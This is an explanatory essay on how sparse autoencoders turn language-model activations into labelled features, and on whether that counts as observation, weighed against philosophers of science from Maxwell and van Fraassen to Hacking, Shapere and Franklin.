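# Does extracting features from a neural network count as observing its internals?

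## How sparse dictionary methods turn activations into features

A neural network turns an input into an output through layers of arithmetic. Each layer computes a list of numbers, called an activation, for each piece of the input. In a language model, the kind of network behind ChatGPT and Claude, the pieces are tokens (words or fragments of words), and an activation may hold from a few hundred to many thousands of numbers. The field of mechanistic interpretability tries to explain a network's behaviour through its activations. Since 2023, much of its work has relied on the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that rewrites each activation as a short list of "features". People or other language models give the features names such as "words beginning with w" or "legal terms and court case references".

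Researchers often compare an SAE to a microscope, which implies that it reveals features already in the network. A sceptic can reply that an SAE is closer to a statistical summary, one of many that would fit the same activations. Judging between these views requires knowing what an SAE computes and at which step its vectors are given verbal labels.

### Exact records, unknown meaning

Neuroscientists record from a small share of a brain's neurons, with noise, and soon lose access to them. The interpretability researcher Chris Olah pointed out in *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021) that anyone with a copy of an artificial network can record every neuron's response to as many inputs as they like, without noise. They can also inspect the strength of every connection, and the neurons don't change from one day to the next. Thomas Fel, who studies vision models, told an interviewer for Harvard's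 *'A beautiful puzzle'* that he thinks of a network as a "glass box" rather than a black one, because all the numbers are visible but nobody yet knows what they mean.

Researchers have access to a network's activations but need a way to interpret them. The obvious way is to take one neuron, or one number in the list, at a time and ask which inputs make it large. This works for some neurons and fails for many others. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic, and they can infer very little about the input from a large value on it.

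### Directions instead of neurons

A list of 512 numbers is also a point in a space of 512 dimensions, and a single neuron is one of infinitely many directions in that space. The meaningful directions may not line up with individual neurons. This is the idea behind the linear representation hypothesis, which took its current form in a paper from the AI company Anthropic. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) calls a representation linear if each feature of the input corresponds to a direction in activation space. If two features have strengths a₁ and a₂ and directions W₁ and W₂, the activation is the sum a₁W₁ + a₂W₂. In an example from *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), a picture of the Matterhorn would produce an activation that lies far along the directions for "tallness", "pyramid" and "peak".

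The best-known evidence that features are directions comes from older work on word embeddings, which are vectors that represent single words. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a result near the vector for "queen". Such findings may not generalise far. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) report that one set of embeddings solved 75% of the analogies in an early test but under 30% in a larger one. They also distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis, that all the features a network uses are directions, from a weak version, that some are. The strong version has counterexamples. Several language models, for instance, arrange the days of the week in a circle. The weak version is consistent with these cases, but mostly because a claim about "some features" is so hard to refute.

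In one experiment in their survey, researchers trained a network on records of the board game Othello and tested whether its activations encoded the state of the board. They used linear probes, simple classifiers that read a property off an activation by taking a weighted sum. Probes for "black stone" versus "white stone" reached only 62 to 75% accuracy, while probes for "my stone" versus "your stone" reached 99%. The network was the same in both cases, so the answer to whether the board was "linearly represented" depended on what the researchers looked for.

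Lee and colleagues note that many papers do not test the hypothesis. These papers treat it as a working assumption that justifies using linear tools, such as the SAE. A standard SAE trained on activations in which the days of the week form a circle would still return a list of directions, because its design allows no other kind of output.

A second hypothesis, called superposition, explains why there should be more meaningful directions than neurons. According to it, networks store more features than they have dimensions by using overlapping directions. This is possible because a space of 512 dimensions has room for only 512 directions at right angles to each other, but far more that are almost at right angles. When one feature is present, others with overlapping directions appear to be slightly present too. This interference stays low if each feature is rare, because two overlapping features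 then seldom occur together.

Elhage and colleagues showed that very small networks trained on artificial data can store more features than they have dimensions, which is called superposition. They gave a network five features to store in two dimensions. When the features occurred often, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When the features became rare, it stored additional ones in overlapping directions. Because the researchers had put the features into the data, superposition in this setting was a fact about the network, not just a way of describing it. They were careful about extending the result to real networks, and recent studies of single neurons dispute how far it extends to large language models.

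### Inside a sparse autoencoder

If superposition holds, recovering the features means solving for thousands of unknown strengths from a few hundred known numbers, a problem with infinitely many solutions. Bricken and colleagues acknowledge that this looks impossible on its surface. It becomes tractable with the added assumption that only a few features are present at any one time. Among all the combinations of directions that add up to the recorded activation, one then looks for a combination that uses few of them. The sparsity assumption therefore partly determines the answer.

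An SAE finds such combinations with two matrix multiplications. The encoder takes the activation x and computes a much longer list z:

z = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

Each entry of z is a latent. The function σ sets most entries to zero, and a latent counts as active on a token if its entry is above zero. The decoder then goes the other way and produces a reconstruction x̂:

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

Each latent has a direction, which is one column of the matrix W_dec. The decoder multiplies each active latent's direction by that latent's value and adds up the results. The full set of directions is the dictionary. Papers commonly call the latents "features", so they are easy to confuse with model features, the variables that the studied network itself may or may not use.

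At the start of training the matrices hold random numbers. Training adjusts them over a very large stock of recorded activations so as to make this quantity, the loss, as small as possible:

L(x) = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ S(z)

The first term is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The second is a penalty S on lists with many or large entries, weighted by the number λ. The two terms conflict because, with a dictionary of fixed size, a sparser description is normally less accurate. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on 8 billion activations from a layer of 512 neurons, with dictionaries ranging from 512 to 131,072 directions. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI used up to 16 million latents for GPT-4 in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024).

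The loss has no term for concepts or for what the network does with the activation in later layers. Bricken and colleagues count the second omission as an advantage, because the effects on the network's output can then serve as an independent check. They also chose an SAE over the more powerful algorithms that mathematicians have developed for the same problem, because a stronger algorithm might recover features that the network itself cannot read. An SAE resembles an ordinary network layer, so it should be able to extract roughly what the network can. This concern arises because a researcher can extract information that is present in an activation but plays no part in the network's own computation.

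Researchers have tried several ways of enforcing sparsity. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) used the L1 penalty, as did the Anthropic team. Gao and colleagues brought in the TopK rule, which *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) then loosened. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) proposed JumpReLU.

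| Rule | How it limits the active latents | Side effect |
|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty | Charges for the sum of all latent values | Shrinks every value, including those of latents that belong in the answer |
| TopK | Keeps the k largest latents on each token and sets the rest to zero | Gives a simple token as many latents as a complex one |
| BatchTopK | Keeps the n × k largest latents across a batch of n tokens | Needs a fixed threshold in place of the batch once training is over |
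| JumpReLU | Gives each latent its own learned threshold and charges for the number of latents above it | Leaves the designer to find the desired sparsity by trial and error |

These rules can determine whether a latent counts as active on a given token, even when the recorded activation is identical. Rajamanoharan and colleagues give the example of a latent whose raw value is high when its feature is present and low, though sometimes still above zero, when the feature is absent. With a threshold of zero, the latent counts as active in many of the absent cases, but with a higher threshold it does not. One of the SAEs that Bussmann and colleagues trained with BatchTopK used a single latent on some tokens and more than 80 on others, where TopK would have assigned the same number to every token.

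### Grading the reconstruction

Researchers usually report two numbers for a trained SAE. L0 is the average number of active latents per token, so a lower L0 means a sparser description. Explained variance measures how accurately the SAE reconstructs the activations. It equals one minus the ratio of the SAE's squared error to the squared error of always guessing the average activation. A value of 0.8 means that the reconstruction captures 80% of the variation in the activations.

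Both numbers measure how well training met its own objective, but good scores don't show that the dictionary is good. Gao and colleagues give the reason in a footnote. An SAE with an unlimited number of latents, one for every point of the space, would score perfectly on both because it could reconstruct each activation exactly with a single active latent, yet its dictionary would have no structure. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) attributes the difficulty of evaluating a dictionary to the lack of ground truth, since there is no list of a real language model's true features to compare it with.

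A more demanding test is to replace the original activation with the reconstruction and measure how much worse the network's predictions become. Gao and colleagues did this to GPT-4 with their 16-million-latent dictionary, and how good the result looks depends on the measure. The SAE recovered 98.2% of the performance on a customary score that compares the damage with the damage from wiping out the activation altogether. But wiping out the activation is so destructive that almost any reconstruction scores well by comparison. GPT-4 with the reconstruction in place predicted text only about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute, so what the SAE leaves out matters a good deal to the network's predictions.

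### From latents to words

After training, a latent has an index but no name. To name it, researchers run a large body of text through the network and the SAE, collect passages on which the latent is active, and look for what those passages have in common. The simplest method uses only the passages with the highest activation values. Nobody can do this by hand for millions of latents, so researchers use a language model to read the passages and identify what they share.

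A latent's label depends on which passages the labelling model is shown. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) showed their model 40 passages of 32 tokens for each latent and varied how they picked them. Passages that activated the latent most strongly gave specific labels that often failed to fit its weaker activity. Passages drawn evenly from the whole range of activation could give labels too broad to mean much. The source of the text also affects which latents appear active. In one SAE with about 131,000 latents, 15% never became active on a sample of 10 million tokens from one collection, compared with 1% on a collection closer to the SAE's own training text. A latent that looks dead, or specific to one narrow subject, may therefore look different on other text. A 32-token window is also likely to miss what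 activates latents that respond to long stretches of context.

Researchers check a label with an auto-interpretability score, a technique from OpenAI's 2023 paper *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. A language model receives the label and some new text, and predicts how active the latent will be on each token. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations, so 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. Cunningham and colleagues reported scores for the first five latents of one dictionary, whose order is arbitrary. "Instances of the letter 'W' and words beginning with 'w'" scored 0.55, and "Legal terms and court case references" scored 0.19. "Actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11, meaning the predictions were slightly negatively correlated with the actual activations. On average, their latents scored well above single neurons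 in the early layers, but the advantage nearly disappeared in the last layer.

A high score can also mislead. Gao and colleagues describe a unit that responds at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The label "stop" scores highly even though the unit ignores most uses of the word, because the scoring text contains too few passages where the label would produce a wrong prediction. Paulo and colleagues therefore prefer to treat a label as a classifier that must distinguish passages that activate the latent from passages that don't. All of these tests concern the inputs that go with a latent's activity, so they leave open what the latent does. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang et al., 2023) examined labels that GPT-4 had written for single neurons. Even the most confident labels had high error rates, and intervening on the neurons showed little or no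 sign that they carried the named concept into the network's output. The study tested neurons rather than latents, but SAE researchers adopted the same labelling method.

### Three directions in a plane

A case small enough to work by hand shows how much the sparsity rule decides. Suppose a layer has two neurons, so that every activation is a point in a plane, and suppose the network uses three model features. Their directions have length one and lie 120 degrees apart:

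f₁ = (1, 0)
f₂ = (−0.5, 0.866)
f₃ = (−0.5, −0.866)

Suppose an input contains the first two features, each at strength one. The activation is f₁ + f₂ = (0.5, 0.866), which has length √(0.25 + 0.75) = 1. A single feature at strength one in the direction (0.5, 0.866) would produce the same activation.

We can compare two candidate dictionaries without considering how an encoder would find the right values. Dictionary A holds f₁, f₂ and f₃, the directions the network uses. Dictionary B holds the three pairs f₁ + f₂, f₁ + f₃ and f₂ + f₃, each of which also has length one. A rebuilds the activation with two latents at value one, while B needs only one latent at that value. Both have zero error, so the first term of the loss is the same, but the L1 penalty is 2λ for A and λ for B. If the features always come in pairs, training therefore favours B, even though it contains none of the directions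 the network uses.

When features occur one at a time, dictionary A is sparser instead. B needs two latents to rebuild f₁ alone, because (f₁ + f₂) + (f₁ + f₃) = (0.5, 0.866) + (0.5, −0.866) = (1, 0). Let p be the share of inputs that contain a pair, with one feature in each of the rest. Dictionary A then uses 1 + p latents on average and dictionary B uses 2 − p, so B uses fewer when pairs make up more than half of the inputs, and A uses fewer when they make up less than half. The network is the same in both cases, so the mix of inputs determines which "features" the method finds. A dictionary with six directions can hold both sets and use one latent for every input, but it doesn't show which three directions the network uses. A TopK rule with k = 2 has no sparsity penalty. Both three-direction dictionaries then reconstruct every input perfectly, and the loss is the same for each.

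Demian Till raised the general worry in *Do sparse autoencoders find “true features”?* in February 2024, arguing that the L1 penalty may reward latents for common combinations. *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* soon reported that trained SAEs do learn such latents on artificial data, in a two-dimensional setting much like the one above. If two features never occur apart, the pair may be the more natural unit for describing the data, as the same post partly concedes. Yet a later layer could still respond to f₁ and ignore f₂. The network would then be treating them as two variables however often they coincide, and an SAE trained only on the activations could not detect the difference.

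### Three claims in one sentence

Anthropic's best-known SAE result is a latent in its model Claude 3 Sonnet with the label "Golden Gate Bridge". When a researcher runs a sentence through such a model and announces that the model is representing the bridge, the announcement bundles together three claims:

1. The network computed this vector on this token.
2. This latent is active on this vector.
3. The model represents this concept.

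The network computed the vector, and anyone can check this by running the network on the same sentence and getting the same numbers. The claim doesn't depend on any assumptions about features, directions or sparsity.

Given the SAE, checking that a latent is active is easy and takes one multiplication and a comparison with a threshold. But the latent exists because somebody trained a dictionary of a certain size, on certain text, under a certain sparsity rule, and a different dictionary would describe the same vector in other terms. It is therefore open to dispute whether the result is a fact about the network or about how one particular dictionary describes its activations. Bricken and colleagues asked early on whether models are in some fundamental sense composed of features or whether features are "just a convenient post-hoc description". They declared themselves agnostic, but took the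 recurrence of similar features across models as a hint of something real.

The claim about the concept goes further still. It can be wrong because the latent corresponds to no variable that the network uses, or because the label misdescribes the variable it does correspond to. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) reviewed 138 studies and distinguished four questions that papers tend to conflate: whether a method recovers the structure present, whether a label predicts a latent's activity, whether an explanation matches the network's own computation, and whether the result is useful. They class a label that rests only on selected examples as weak evidence. Even a successful intervention can mislead. In one case they discuss, researchers changed a model's answer by editing its activations along a direction, but the edit activated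 a pathway to the output that the model had not been using, so the direction did not show how the model normally arrived at its answer.

When people talk about looking inside a model, they generally mean the claim about the concept, but the exactness they have in mind belongs to the record of the vector. Getting from the vector to the concept depends on a trained dictionary with adjustable settings. Having settings doesn't by itself rule out observation, since microscopes have them too. The question is which of the three claims reports an observation.

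## What philosophers count as observation, from microscopes to neutrino detectors

Whether any of the three claims in the Golden Gate Bridge example reports an observation depends on what observation requires, which philosophers of science disagree about. *Re-assessing the experiment/observation divide* finds some fault with every general definition, partly because scientists adapt the word to their inquiry. The philosophers' classic cases are still useful because in each one somebody had to explain why people should believe what a particular instrument shows, and we can ask whether the same reasons apply to an SAE.

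### From the windowpane to the microscope

Grover Maxwell argued in *The Ontological Status of Theoretical Entities* (1962) that no natural boundary separates observing from inferring. He told the story of Jones, a scientist who lived before microscopes and guessed that organisms too small to see, which he called "crobes", carried disease between people. Disinfection based on this guess cut the death rate by 40% in ten years. Philosophers of his day objected that crobes were unobservable in principle and so at best a convenient fiction. Some of them changed their minds after the microscope was invented.

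The argument behind the story relies on a series of cases. One can look through a vacuum, a windowpane, spectacles, binoculars, a low-power microscope and a high-power one, and there is no clear step at which seeing becomes something else. If looking through glass didn't count as observing, a person at a closed window would only infer that it is raining, and would have to open the window to observe the rain. Scientists do draw lines for particular purposes. For example, someone measuring a microscope's resolution won't take its images for granted. But the line moves with the purpose, and moving it doesn't change what exists. Maxwell added a second series, of molecules, which runs from hydrogen, through viruses that only an electron microscope can show, to a diamond, a single molecule large enough to hold in the hand. It would be strange to call the virus less real than the diamond.

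The two ends of a gradual series can still differ, as noon differs from midnight even though dusk has no sharp beginning. Bas van Fraassen, the best-known defender of a boundary, could therefore admit that it is vague. He needs one because of his view of science, constructive empiricism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructive Empiricism* quotes the definition, which says that accepting a theory "involves as belief only that it is empirically adequate", meaning that it is right about observable things. In *The Scientific Image* (1980) he counted as observable whatever people could perceive without instruments if they were in the right place. Jupiter's moons qualify because astronauts could see them from close up, according to a passage quoted in Ahmed's *The epistemological status of the direct and indirect observation distinction* (2025). A blood platelet doesn't qualify,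 because nobody can shrink to its size. Van Fraassen also compared the vapour trail of a jet with the track of an electron in a cloud chamber. Similar physical processes produce both, but one can look ahead of the vapour trail and find the jet, and nobody can find the electron that way.

Twenty years later, in *Constructive Empiricism Now* (2001), van Fraassen asked readers to think of a microscope as an engine that creates new things to see, rather than as a window. He compares its images to rainbows. Two people looking at a rainbow locate it in different places, so there is no coloured arch in the sky. But the rainbow isn't a private illusion either, since cameras record it and it always appears at the same angle of 42 degrees. He calls such images "public hallucinations" and includes reflections in water among them. When a tree is reflected in a pond, however, we can also look at the tree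 and measure how the two correspond, which shows that the reflection is a picture of it. With a microscope's image of a paramecium, we have to postulate the correspondence. Van Fraassen grants that people can consistently treat the image as a picture of a real creature, but denies that accepting the science obliges them to.

The boundary between the observable and the unobservable is hard to defend as a guide to what one should believe. Ahmed recounts Paul Churchland's objection that nobody has seen a planet in a distant galaxy, so a belief about such a planet goes beyond the evidence just as a belief about an electron does. The possibility of travelling there doesn't make the inference any safer today. Maxwell had already imagined a human mutant who could see ultraviolet light or X-rays. Such a birth would arguably move the boundary while changing nothing in the world except one pair of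 eyes. The example of the tree and the pond is easier to defend. It implies that we can trust an image as a picture only if somebody can compare it with the original by another route, and even people who believe that paramecia exist can accept this requirement.

### A shrunken grid and a needle

Ian Hacking looked for such routes among working microscopists. In *Microscopes*, a chapter of his 1983 book *Representing and Intervening* that develops a 1981 article, he criticises philosophers for treating the microscope as a tube that one simply peers through. A microscope differs from a magnifying glass in more than strength, contrary to what Maxwell's series suggests. The physicist Ernst Abbe explained in 1873 that a microscope's image forms when light bent by the specimen's fine structure recombines with light that passed straight through. Ordinary vision doesn't work like this, and later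 microscopes depart from it further by using polarised light, electrons or even sound.

Hacking proposes that we see *with* a microscope when its image is a good map of the interactions between the specimen and the radiation. A good map preserves the spatial relations of some structure in the specimen, once we discount artefacts. The signal may pass through a computer. But if someone studies a cell and then paints an accurate picture of it on a screen, people who look at the picture aren't seeing the cell, because no chain of physical events runs from the cell to the picture.

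We still need a way to know that a map is good. In 1800 Xavier Bichat, often regarded as the founder of the study of living tissues, would not allow a microscope in his laboratory. His caution was reasonable, because as late as the 1860s microscopists were still debating whether certain globules belonged to living matter, and the globules turned out to be artefacts of the instrument. Hacking's case for trusting modern microscopes begins with a metal disc barely visible to the naked eye. Its makers draw a large grid in ink, with a letter in each square, shrink it photographically and deposit metal on the result. A dozen kinds of microscope all show the squares and letters the makers drew. A sceptic would have to suppose that the shrinking produced something other than a grid, and that every microscope happens to make this other thing look like one.

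Microscopists use these discs to find their place on a specimen. Electron microscopes show small dots, called dense bodies, in blood platelets, and Hacking's mentor Richard Skaer suspected that the microscope was producing them. The laboratory mounted slices of platelet on lettered grids and photographed them with an electron microscope, then treated them with a fluorescent stain and photographed the same squares with a light microscope. The dots appeared in the same arrangement in both sets of photographs. The two processes have almost no physics in common, so it would be "a preposterous coincidence" if both produced the same artefact. Skaer gave up his suspicion within five minutes, and he didn't need to know what the dots were to conclude that they were in the cell.

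For Hacking, intervention is also part of what entitles a biologist to say "I see it". The biologist can push a glass needle through a cell wall, turn a screw large enough to see and feel, and watch fluid leave the needle's tip inside the cell. Older usage, by contrast, separated observation, such as looking at a berry on the vine, from experiment, such as adding reagents to its juice (an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theory and Observation in Science*).

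Hacking's argument from the grid is partly circular, because he says we know the discs are made reliably from checking them with microscopes. Instrument makers also spend years correcting their prototypes and are unlikely to sell one that fails to show a known structure, so selection may explain some of the agreement among finished microscopes. Neither point much weakens the case of the dense bodies, which nobody had used to tune the instruments. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics* points out a more serious gap. The argument from coincidence is correct but incomplete, because sometimes only one type of apparatus exists and nobody can intervene on the object. Hacking himself did not think agreement was conclusive, and he knew that it doesn't identify the structure. In 1947 *Life* magazine printed an electron micrograph on its cover as the first photograph of the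 gene. The biologist Gunther Stent said the title made no sense at the time, because nobody knew enough about genes to say what the picture showed.

### Observing the centre of the Sun

Physicists can't place an instrument in the Sun's core. Light produced there takes about 10,000 years to reach the surface, the physicist Paul Langacker estimates in The Pennsylvania Gazette's *The Particle Sleuths*, and it collides so many times on the way that it carries little information about the reactions that produced it. Neutrinos, particles that hardly interact with matter, come straight out, so physicists speak of using them to look at the core directly. Physics Today's *A rare glimpse into the solar core* describes the measurements of Borexino, an underground detector in Italy, in these terms, though nobody sees the core and the neutrinos form no picture of it.

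Shapere (1982), in *The Concept of Observation in Science and Philosophy*, argued that philosophers should take such talk seriously and stop tying observation to perception. By his definition, which Ahmed quotes, we directly observe a thing if an appropriate receptor receives information that has travelled from the thing without interference. The receptor can be an underground tank as well as an eye. By this standard, we directly observe the Sun's core through its neutrinos but not through its light.

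Getting from a few particle counts to the centre of the Sun takes a great deal of physics, but Shapere argued that calculation doesn't turn an observation into an inference in the sense that matters for knowledge. In his view, a conclusion is inferential in that sense when scientists have a specific reason to doubt it. Without such a reason, it can count as an observation however long the calculation.

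His own example shows how risky this is. The first astronomical neutrino detector started work in 1968 and soon registered fewer solar neutrinos than predicted, by a factor of 3.3 (Kitchin 2020, *Detectors*). It responded to only one of the three types of neutrino, and physicists later established that solar neutrinos change type on their way to Earth. The accepted theory in 1982 left out this change, so the condition of undisturbed transmission looked satisfied when it wasn't. The shortfall was a reason for doubt, but physicists couldn't tell from it whether the fault lay with the theory of the Sun, the detector or the journey.

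Ahmed concludes more broadly that confidence comes in degrees and depends on how well people understand each step. A long chain of well-understood steps can deserve more trust than a short one that nobody can explain. Where the receptor begins is also partly a matter of choice. In 1981 astronomers demonstrated that gravitational waves exist by using radio telescopes to follow a pair of stars that was losing energy. In 2016 the LIGO-Virgo collaboration announced the first "direct detection", made with instruments on Earth. If the pair of stars is described as part of the 1981 detector, both detections are direct. According to Ahmed, the philosopher Elder objects to this description because experimenters can intervene on the instruments on Earth, and so test and calibrate them, but can do nothing to the stars. An SAE can likewise be treated as the last part of the receptor or as the first step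 of interpretation. By Elder's criterion, it belongs to the receptor only if researchers can calibrate it.

### The melting point of lead

Bogen and Woodward (1988), in *Saving the Phenomena*, thought that disputes about what counts as observing distract from how scientists justify their conclusions. They distinguished data from phenomena. Woodward (1989) described data as roughly what registers on a measuring or recording device, such as one thermometer reading or one photograph of particle tracks. Phenomena are features of the world that are stable and general enough for a theory to explain.

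The melting point of lead is a phenomenon. To find it, an experimenter heats some powdered lead in a thin tube, reads the thermometer when the tube changes colour, and repeats this many times. The readings differ slightly because the thermometer lags and the experimenter's attention varies. Their mean is about 327 °C, although no single reading has to equal it. So nobody has observed that lead melts at 327 °C; people have inferred it from the readings they observed. The inference can still be sound, depending on assumptions about the errors, for instance that they are independent and as likely to be positive as negative. Deciding whether the experimenter "really sees" the melting point would not help to check these assumptions. Bogen and Woodward accept that scientists also use "observe" to mean "detect", and they don't object when a physicist reports observing a particle in that sense.

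The statistics used to get from data to phenomenon can build in an assumption about the phenomenon itself, though their account makes this step look like a matter of handling errors. Averaging the readings makes sense only if all the samples have the same melting point. If half of them were tin, which melts at 232 °C, the mean would be about 280 °C, a temperature at which neither metal melts. With enough readings, the experimenter could still report that mean with a small standard error. The raw readings would form two clusters, so anyone who looked at them would notice the mistake. An SAE's training objective has the same role as the average. It turns billions of exact readings into a set of directions, on the assumption that each reading is a sum of a few of those directions.

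### Theory in the instrument and in the observer

Philosophers call observation theory-laden when it depends on the observer's prior beliefs. Those beliefs may be about the instrument. Pierre Duhem, a French physicist and philosopher, pointed out that when the stars are not where a theory predicts, an astronomer can always keep the theory and blame the telescope. Prior beliefs may also shape what the observer sees. Hanson (1965), in *Patterns of Discovery*, describes two biologists looking at the same slide of a cell. One sees a clot left by bad staining, and the other sees a cell organ, the Golgi body. Hanson denied that the two have the same experience and only interpret it differently. In his view, a physicist looking at an X-ray tube sees something that a baby looking at it does not. Thomas Kuhn extended the idea to scientific communities, whose shared theories and training affect what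 their members see.

Beliefs don't change everything about observation, however. In a familiar illusion, two lines still look unequal to a person who has measured them and knows they are equal. Fodor (1984), in *Observation Reconsidered*, defended theory-neutral observation on psychological grounds, while admitting that perception involves inference. The dispute over the Golgi body also ended when electron microscopes showed the structure without the disputed stains. And in a case Hacking gives, users of the field emission microscope kept trusting the same images of molecules after their theory of the instrument changed. They first thought it showed something like the molecules' shadows, and later learned that it worked by diffraction.

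The charge that an observation is *theory-laden* is thus too broad to settle much, because it matters a good deal which theory the instrument relies on. *Observation and growth in scientific knowledge* (1986) argues that philosophers relied on the term to explain more than it could. Hacking could argue that biologists learn to see with a microscope by practice, and that the physics involved is independent of the cells they study, so a mistake about light wouldn't favour one theory of the cell over another. An SAE's assumptions of linearity and sparsity, however, are about the network being studied, and they are two of the main hypotheses that its results are supposed to support. A dictionary of sparse directions is therefore weak evidence that the network uses sparse directions.

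### Ruling out artefacts

The physicist and philosopher Allan Franklin collected strategies that experimenters use when the argument from coincidence is not available. One is calibration. A new type of spectrometer should reproduce the Balmer series, a known pattern of lines in the light from hydrogen, before anyone believes what it shows about an unknown substance. Another, also listed by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is to check that the apparatus reproduces artefacts that ought to be there. If a chemist has dissolved a sample in oil, the oil's own spectrum should appear in the result, and its absence means something is wrong. A third is intervention. According to the encyclopedia, predicting the effect of a manipulation and then observing it supports confidence in both the apparatus and the observation.

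Particle physicists have a rule for when they can say they "observed" something. *Re-assessing the experiment/observation divide* quotes a remark by Franklin that such a claim requires a result at least five standard deviations above background, which is what the detector would register if the thing did not exist. The chance of a pure fluctuation that large is less than one in a million. Even a striking signal therefore doesn't count as an observation in this sense until physicists have worked out how often the apparatus produces such signals by itself.

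The sociologist Harry Collins argued that calibration is circular. As Perovic (2017) summarises the argument in *Experimenter's regress argument, empiricism, and the calibration of the Large Hadron Collider*, experimenters call an instrument good because it gives good results, and call the results good because they come from a good instrument, so only an agreement from outside the experiment can break the circle. Collins's best-known example was the early search for gravitational waves, where nobody knew what a correct result would look like. Franklin replied that this case is atypical. In most experiments, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Experiment in Physics*, the signal used for calibration is adequate, as hydrogen light is for a spectrometer. Perovic takes a position between the two, arguing that physicists at the Large Hadron Collider calibrate and measure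 in closely connected procedures, so calibration is less independent of the results than Franklin supposed, but the connection is too intricate to be a simple circle.

Interpretability research is in some ways closer to Collins's example than to Franklin's. Researchers can build small networks with known features and use them for calibration. But without a list of a large language model's features, nobody can check directly how well the small networks represent it.

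### Five tests for a feature extractor

These arguments yield five tests. None defines observation, and the philosophers above would not all give them the same weight.

1. *A known causal path from object to reading.* This comes from Shapere's conditions and from Hacking's contrast between a digitised image and a painting. The path from an activation to a latent's value is completely known. A path from a model feature to the latent is harder to establish, because it begins at something whose existence is in question. The test is also easy to pass: the lenses that Bichat banned had a causal path too.
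2. *Calibration on known specimens.* An SAE should recover features that researchers have planted in a network or its data, as a microscope recovers the letters on the grid. The specimen has to be realistic enough for success on it to mean something elsewhere.
3. *Agreement between independent instruments.* The dense bodies were convincing because electron transmission and fluorescence could hardly share a fault. Two SAEs with the same loss function share their most important assumptions, so their agreement is more like that of two microscopes of the same make.
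4. *Successful intervention.* Changing the network's activations along a latent's direction, known as steering, should have the effect that the latent's label predicts. An effect that almost any disturbance would produce doesn't count.
5. *Silence on a blank control.* On a specimen that lacks the thing sought, the instrument should report nothing, or clearly less. For an SAE the specimen might be a network that has learned nothing.

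The other tests are difficult to interpret without the blank control. If an SAE also gives tidy, nameable latents on a network with no learned features, then tidy latents on a trained network are not much evidence of learned features, even though the causal path is known and a second SAE gives similar latents.

### Where each author would draw the line

The table applies these philosophers' criteria to neural networks, which none of them discussed in the works above. Its middle column concerns a latent as a sign of a model feature, since nobody doubts that the latent exists as a unit of the SAE.

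| | Activation | Latent | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maxwell | Observed, for most purposes | Theoretical for now, like Jones's crobes, and possibly real | Part of the theory |
| Van Fraassen | Detected; a person observes only the printed numbers | A new phenomenon that the SAE creates | Open to acceptance without belief |
| Hacking | A reading, comparable to a micrograph | Seen, if other instruments and interventions confirm it | Premature until people know what the structure does |
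| Shapere | Directly observed | Inferred, while there is specific reason for doubt | Inferred |
| Bogen and Woodward | Data | An estimate from data, possibly of a phenomenon | A claim about the phenomenon |
| Franklin | Valid after checks on the recording | Valid once checks have ruled out artefacts | In need of checks of its own |
| Hanson | The same numbers for every observer | Seen differently by people with different training | Already present in how the researcher sees the examples |

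Only van Fraassen's view makes it hard to say whether the activation is observed. A person with the network's weights and enough time could in principle calculate it by hand, without an instrument. But calculating a number is not perceiving an object, so it is doubtful that this would make the activation observable in his sense. For the other philosophers, the recorded vector is as good a reading as science offers. They also agree, for different reasons, that a label such as "Golden Gate Bridge" goes beyond observation. The nearest precedent is *Life*'s photograph of the gene, a genuine picture with a caption that went beyond what anyone knew.

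The main disagreement is over whether the latent is observed. By Shapere's criterion it is an inference at present, because the two-neuron example in the previous section gives a specific reason for doubt. The pairs in that example rebuild the activations just as well as the features that the network uses. If researchers removed that reason, Shapere would have to change his verdict. Hacking would change his after a few good experiments, without waiting for a theory of how networks represent things. Bogen and Woodward would regard the word "observed" as unimportant and ask how reliable the estimate is. These positions differ less in practice than they seem to, since in all three the answer depends on evidence that researchers could collect.

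### What writers on interpretability say

Philosophers and researchers who work on neural networks have begun to take up the problem. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call interpretability a "strange science" because it uses the methods of natural science on objects that are artificial and mathematical. Its observations are exact and its experiments perfectly repeatable. But they treat features as unseen entities that researchers must posit and discover, as physicists did with subatomic particles. This puts the boundary of observation where Bogen and Woodward would, between the recorded numbers and the variables that explain them.

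They also propose that an explanation is "explanatorily faithful" to the extent that the intermediate activations it implies match the network's at each layer. This standard is stricter than requiring the explanation to predict the network's output, since two procedures can give the same output by different steps. But it doesn't distinguish between the rival dictionaries in the two-neuron example, because both reproduce the activation perfectly and so count as entirely faithful at that layer.

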